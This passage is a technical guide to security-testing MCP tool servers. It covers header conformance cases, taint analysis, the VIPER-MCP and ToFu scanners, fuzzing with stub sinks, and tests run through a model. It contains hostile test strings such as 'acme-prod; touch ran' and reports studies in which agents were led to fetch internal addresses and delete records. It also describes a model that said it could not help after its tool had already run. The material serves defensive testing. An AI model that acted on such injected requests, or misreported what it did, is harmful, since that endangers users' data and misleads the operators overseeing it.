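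The test has to run on the same Unicode version as the live server, which may use an older release of Python or Node than the developer's laptop. Python reports its Unicode version as `unicodedata.unidata_version` and Node as `process.versions.unicode`. A one-line test that compares this version with an expected value will fail when somebody upgrades, reminding the team to review the differences. The confusables table needs a separate version check because it usually comes from another package.

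namespace-guard has a command called `drift` that paultendo recommends for detecting such changes when Node updates its Unicode data. It is a poor substitute for the comparison above. According to the library's own documentation, `drift` compares the library's two confusables tables with each other, using the 31 composability characters. A new version of Node alters neither those tables, which come with the library, nor the way NFKC treats existing characters. Only the three of the 31 that arrived in Unicode 16.0 could give a new result, when Node moves up from an older version.

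### Conformance cases for MCP headers

A server that receives `workspace` in an HTTP header as well as in the body can take many of its tests from SEP-2243, the proposal that introduced those headers. Model Context Protocol lists edge cases there that conformance tests must cover, including these:

| Case | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Header name in capitals | `MCP-METHOD: tools/call` | Server accepts |
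| Method in capitals | `Mcp-Method: TOOLS/CALL` | Server refuses |
| Spaces inside a value | `us west 1` | Client sends it unchanged |
| Tab at the start | `\tindented` | Client encodes it in Base64 |
| Empty string | `""` | Client sends a header with an empty value |
| Null argument | `null` | Client sends no header |
| Base64 without its padding | `=?base64?SGVsbG8?=` | Server refuses |
| Base64 with invalid characters | `=?base64?SGVs!!!bG8=?=` | Server refuses |
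| Missing suffix | `=?base64?SGVsbG8=` | Server treats it as literal text |

The row with invalid characters catches a mistake that is easy to make in Python. By default, `base64.b64decode` discards characters that don't belong to Base64, so it decodes `SGVs!!!bG8=` to "Hello" without an error. A server has to pass `validate=True` to refuse it:

```python
def decode_header(text):
    if text.startswith("=?base64?") and text.endswith("?="):
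        return base64.b64decode(text[9:-2], validate=True).decode("utf-8")
    return text
```

Encoding and decoding also suit a property-based test, because decoding an encoded value should always return the original. The test can cross languages, such as by encoding with the `EncodeValue` method that Model Context Protocol documents for C# and decoding in Python. The input `=?base64?=` is worth adding by hand because its required prefix and suffix share a question mark. `decode_header` reads it as an encoded empty string, while a decoder that uses the pattern `=\?base64\?(.*)\?=` reads it as literal text. A client that follows the specification's wording avoids the ambiguity by encoding this value before sending it.

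Some of the proposal's cases are wrong or out of date, including those with the old error code and the uppercase `=?BASE64?`. One has the client send `3.14159`, although the proposal forbids headers for arguments that may hold fractions. Another expects a header on an argument inside an object to be rejected, although both the proposal and the current Model Context Protocol specification allow it. The expected results for all these cases should come from the current specification. The project has adopted the same principle for its official tests and treats any test that contradicts the specification as a bug.

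That principle comes from SEP-2484, a later Model Context Protocol proposal, which requires tests for every new proposal that changes how programs communicate. A file accompanying the tests must link every MUST and SHOULD to a test or explain why it has none. The hosting company could keep a similar list for `workspace`, with one line for each rule naming the test that fails if a programmer removes that rule.

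A project can pass the official suite despite known failures. Plain Framework, a Python web framework, has a list of tests that its developers expect to fail. The list includes the test for validating `Mcp-Param` headers because the framework doesn't support that optional feature yet. A run can still succeed when listed tests fail, but it fails if any of them pass, so the developers have to keep the list current.

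Official MCP libraries need to pass every conformance test to reach the project's highest support tier and 80% to reach the next. SEP-2484 exempts security advice from conformance testing if it doesn't affect the messages themselves, so a library can pass every test and still deliver `--all` to a tool that never checks its arguments.

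## Testing the whole tool, with and without the model

A tool can be unsafe even if its validator is correct. The hosting company might add a second tool, `show_logs`, whose author forgets to call the validator. If customers can schedule overnight restarts, a background job might read the workspace name from a queue without checking it. The string can also change after the check. If the server appends a region from a second argument, turning `acme-prod` into `acme-prod-eu`, the added part may be unchecked.

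Libraries may also do less checking than developers assume. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript libraries for MCP with the protocol's specification and confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript library. The Python library accepted 1001 for a setting that the schema limits to between 0 and 1. Both libraries had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite. The gaps concern MCP's own messages, not the arguments of individual tools, but a developer who relies on a declared limit should still test the server with a value that violates that limit.

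### Following an argument to the sink

Taint analysis searches source code for unchecked paths, usually without running it. It needs three lists: sources, where untrusted data enters; sinks, where it could do harm; and sanitizers, the steps that make it safe. The analyser marks each value from a source as tainted and follows it through assignments, function calls and string operations. It reports every path on which a tainted value reaches a sink without passing a sanitizer.

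Here are ten lines of the company's server:

```python
def restart(args):
    name = args["workspace"]                                # source
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}", name):
        reject("bad name")
    return run("restart " + name)

def show_logs(args):
    name = args["workspace"]                                # source
    return run("logs " + name)

def run(command):
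    return subprocess.run("wsctl " + command, shell=True)   # sink
```

In `show_logs`, the taint passes from `name` to the joined string, then to `command` and the shell. The report is correct, since `acme-prod; id` would run `id`. The pattern check makes the path from `restart` safe. An analyser that doesn't recognize the check as a sanitizer raises a false alarm, but one that accepts any regular expression as a sanitizer will miss the flaw if somebody replaces `fullmatch` with an unanchored search.

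Analysers also miss flaws when the sink is a library function that isn't on their list, or when one program stores a name in a database and another reads it back. They raise further false alarms on tools that are meant to run commands.

The measured rate of false alarms depends on what counts as a false alarm. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a scanner, MCPInspect, that flagged 377 servers in one registry. The researchers checked 41 of them by hand and found 4 false alarms. That sample is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 23%, and it does not measure how many flaws the scanner missed. In a comparison in *ToFu*, by Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), CodeQL's extended set of security queries flagged 95 of 273 servers. On the servers the researchers examined closely, most of the rules that fired concerned matters unrelated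 to tool arguments, such as disabled certificate checks.

### VIPER-MCP

A taint report shows that a path exists in the code, not that a model would ever send a harmful value along it. *VIPER-MCP*, published in May 2026, describes a program that tests both. It works as follows:

1. CodeQL treats the parameters of each tool as sources and looks for paths to functions that run commands, request URLs or open files. The list of sinks has 93 functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python.
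2. A second set of queries finds the function that contains each path, and so the tool it belongs to. The first set reports only files and lines.
3. The program starts the server with a hook on each suspect sink, which records the arguments that arrive there.
4. A language model writes requests meant to bring an agent to the suspect tool, and an agent connected to the server carries them out.
5. If the agent chooses another tool, the program rewords the request. If the agent chooses the right tool but the test value doesn't reach the sink intact, the program changes the value.
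6. Another model judges the records. In the large scan, a finding counted only if the agent called the intended tool, the value reached the sink and the call had an observable effect.

The researchers ran the program on 39,884 public repositories. It found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. On a random sample of 500 servers, a scan took about 15 minutes on average, and the static analysis took only 83 seconds of that.

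To measure error rates, they used 130 servers with known flaws and 130 in which two experts had found none:

| Scanner | False alarms on 130 sound servers | Misses on 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |

The miss rate is biased low, because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers came from VIPER-MCP's own discoveries. If it found all 67 again, its 10 misses were all among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%. The paper attributes the misses to kinds of flaw the program doesn't look for, such as SQL injection.

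VIPER-MCP had a higher false alarm rate in another test. Ananto and colleagues ran it on their 273 servers. Its static stage flagged 48, and its agent confirmed one exploit in each of 11. Four of the 11 were in tools whose purpose is to run code or commands, with names like `python_repl` and `applescript_execute`. VIPER-MCP's own definition of a vulnerability excludes such tools, so by that standard more than a third of the confirmed findings were false. Ananto and colleagues were promoting a rival program, but the tools' names make this result hard to dispute.

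### Fuzzing a tool server

A fuzzer calls a program with many generated inputs and checks for failures. Random bytes are nearly useless against an MCP tool, because the schema check rejects them before the tool's own code runs. A schema-aware fuzzer reads the tool's input schema, fills every argument with a value of the right type, and puts a hostile string where the schema allows one.

The fuzzer also has to recognize failures that don't cause a crash. A file tool that reads `/etc/passwd` returns normally, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss the failure. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary bugs, many of which produced well-formed responses.

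ToFu, the fuzzer that Ananto and colleagues built, uses the tool's description to decide what counts as a failure. For example, if an argument is described as a path within a workspace, opening a file elsewhere is a failure. A language model reads the description, chooses suitable checks from a fixed set of 74, and adapts stored attack strings to the schema. ToFu then calls the tool repeatedly for 60 seconds without a model, building further inputs from those that reach new parts of the code. In Python servers, hooks record the files, programs and network addresses that the tool uses. ToFu has no such hooks for JavaScript servers, so it mostly checks whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused.

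On the 273 servers, ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. The researchers rejected 103 after checking them by hand and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 reproducible bugs in 118 servers:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output: the tool returns dangerous input unescaped | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
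| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

The total somewhat overstates the danger, since reflected output is often harmless unless a browser or similar program renders it. The 58 log injections are directly relevant to identifiers, because they come from line breaks that a tool copied into its log. Command injection is rare here, although it makes up half of the reported flaws counted in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*.

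Getting a server to run properly was harder than finding inputs. ToFu could call at least one tool on 417 servers, but calls succeeded on only 273 of them. The rest lacked a password or a database, or failed in some other way. On one server for the Sitecore publishing system, ToFu called 123 tools and only one succeeded, because the others failed at the login. Finding no problems in those 122 tools is therefore no evidence that they are safe.

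Results also vary between runs. Three identical runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. A team that fuzzes once and fixes everything it finds should expect to find more in the next run.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, used direct calls on a larger scale. His program, Corvus, tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July 2026, and the work led to 68 vulnerability reports. An outsider can't put hooks inside someone else's server, so Corvus relied on outward signs. For instance, one tool took 11.9 seconds to respond when given the address of a cloud provider's internal service, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand because such signs can mislead. A tool that repeats its argument in an error message may look as if it had executed it. A company testing its own server can avoid most of this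 guesswork by recording what reaches the sink.

### Sinks that can't do damage

Fuzzing can damage the machine it runs on. During ToFu's runs, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another ended terminal sessions it didn't own, and a third started processes without limit. Tests like these belong in a container or virtual machine with no real credentials, no route to production systems, and limits on memory and processes.

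The recording program that stands in for `wsctl`, called a stub, can be very short:

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import json, os, sys

with open(os.environ["WSCTL_LOG"], "a") as log:
    log.write(json.dumps(sys.argv[1:]) + "\n")
```

The test saves this file as `wsctl` in a temporary folder and puts that folder first on `PATH`, the list of folders where the system looks for programs. If the server is set to start `wsctl` by its full path, the test also has to change that path, or the server will run the real program.

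The stub replaces `wsctl` but not the shell. If the tool passes its command to a shell, the shell will still run whatever follows a semicolon, so the test string should contain a harmless command that leaves a trace. `touch ran` creates an empty file called `ran`. In this test, `box` starts the server in a temporary folder with the stub in place:

```python
BAD = ["acme-prod; touch ran", "--all", "acme-prod\n", "\u0430cme-prod"]

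@pytest.mark.parametrize("tool", tools_with_argument("workspace"))
@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", BAD, ids=ascii)
def test_bad_name_stops(box, tool, name):
    assert not box.call(tool, "acme-prod").get("isError")  # the tool works
    box.clear_log()
    assert box.call(tool, name).get("isError")             # it refuses the name
    assert box.wsctl_calls() == []                         # wsctl never ran
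    assert not (box.folder / "ran").exists()               # no shell ran touch
```

`tools_with_argument` reads the server's own list of tools, so the test covers `show_logs` as soon as someone adds it. The first assertion guards against the Sitecore problem. Without it, a server that fails at login would pass the test because it would refuse every bad name. Scheduled restarts need a separate test that also runs the background job, since the damage would happen when that job runs.

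A test of a file tool can create a permitted folder and, next to it, a forbidden one containing a file with a random string. If the string appears in a reply, the tool has read outside its folder. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such strings, called canaries, in files, environment variables and tool arguments. In a second pass over 33 repositories, canaries appeared in the output of 12. Some of these cases were probably harmless, since a tool may have good reason to repeat its argument. The test can also miss a leak if the tool compresses or encrypts the text before returning it. Their scanner skipped tools whose names suggested deleting, writing or running something, but a company can test those too by using stubs and temporary folders.

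Each test run for a database tool should rebuild a disposable database with invented rows for two customers. This database should run the same software as the live one, since SQLite and MySQL, for example, compare accented names differently. For a tool that fetches URLs, a small local web server can record each request.

### What changes when a model makes the call

All the tests above call the tool directly. A team could instead ask a model in plain words to restart `acme-prod; touch ran`, but the result would depend on the model as well as the tool.

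Besides planting a review, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian typed requests for internal addresses straight into the chat of TicketOracle, their concert assistant. The prompt had no list of permitted URLs, and the tool itself checked nothing. This table gives the number of successes in ten trials:

| Model | Read user records | Delete a record | Delete a record, with an empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
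| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tool was equally unsafe in every row. A developer who tested it only with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 would have seen no failure, but a forged call or a different model could still have triggered the flaw.

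A model can also refuse to write the test. *VIPER-MCP* tried five models in each role on the 130 vulnerable servers. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and judging the requests, the program triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, depending on which model acted as the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and judging them, it triggered flaws in at most two, because the model refused to write the requests. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4-mini wrote and judged the requests, the program still triggered flaws in 83.

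The result is more confusing when a call goes through with a different string. In one of VIPER-MCP's case studies, the agent replaced a path containing `..` with a numeric ID. In another, it escaped the quotation marks and semicolons in a test value, so the vulnerable tool received a harmless name. Ananto and colleagues saw a similar case with a server for the Directus database software. VIPER-MCP's static stage had found a real flaw, but its agent called the tool with the address of a public example page, and VIPER-MCP did not confirm the flaw. ToFu found it by sending hostile addresses directly to the tool.

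A direct test may also fail to deliver an invalid message to the server because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a test client built on an MCP library may be unable to construct one. The test should send the JSON directly, without the library, and check that the server received exactly that text.

The model's reply is poor evidence of what the tool did. In a demonstration by Ananto and colleagues, a small Llama model replied that it couldn't help with a dangerous request after the tool had already run. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian counted the first two columns of the table as successes only if the model also repeated the fetched data to the user, so a model that made the request without repeating the data would score zero. For deletions with an empty reply, they used the server's log, which is the better measure for testing a tool.

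Tests through a model are still necessary, because a programmer can't guess everything a model will write. The company can collect a few hundred requests in customers' own words, such as "restart our production site", give them to the model, and log every value that arrives in `workspace`. The log might contain `acme_prod`, `Acme-Prod` or a name with a trailing space. It also shows how often the validator refuses a call that the user wanted, and whether the model corrects the name after reading the error. A second set of runs can test whether misleading text in a support ticket changes the `workspace` value the model writes.

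### Reporting rates by model version

A failure rate from tests through a model means little without the number of runs in which the test string reached the tool. Suppose the company asks two models, 100 times each, to use a workspace called `acme-prod; touch ran`, and the results are these:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| The model called the tool | 40 | 95 |
| The string arrived unchanged | 0 | 60 |
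| The shell ran `touch` | 0 | 60 |

The tool failed every time it received the string. Its failure rate is 60% with model B but 0% with model A, because model A never passed it the string, so those runs didn't test how the tool handles it.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty in another kind of test. The researchers made tools return false information, such as a confirmation of a flight change that never happened, and studied whether agents relied on it. An agent that relies on a false confirmation after seeing the real booking has made a worse mistake than one that never saw the booking, but the agent decides which records to look up. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point, but it saw that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of them. The paper recommends reporting how many runs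 met the condition that a claim is about.

Each trial should start a new conversation. When TicketOracle's trials shared a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the same request was repeated. Even ten independent trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

The report should give the exact model version, the date, the temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's choices vary), the system prompt and the tool description, because changing any of them can change the rate. Results for different versions should stay separate, since an average over the seven models in the TicketOracle table, for example, would not describe any one of them. Tests still need to be repeated at temperature zero, because Ananto and colleagues found that VIPER-MCP's agent made different choices from run to run even at that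 setting.

### Dividing the work

The company should use direct tests to decide whether the tool is safe to release. These tests are fast and cheap, they pass the exact string to the tool, and a single false accept is enough to block a change. The company can run them on every code change, together with a taint analysis that looks for new paths to a sink. The analysis also covers code the tests can't reach, such as a tool that needs a customer's login. Fuzzing takes longer, so the company can run it overnight and add every confirmed finding to the direct tests.

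Tests through a model should measure which names the model writes, how often the validator refuses a legitimate request, and how often planted text changes an argument. The company should repeat these tests when it changes the model, the system prompt or a tool description. A low rate of bad names is no reason to relax the validator. The company should also add a direct test for any new kind of bad name in the log, so that later checks don't need a model.
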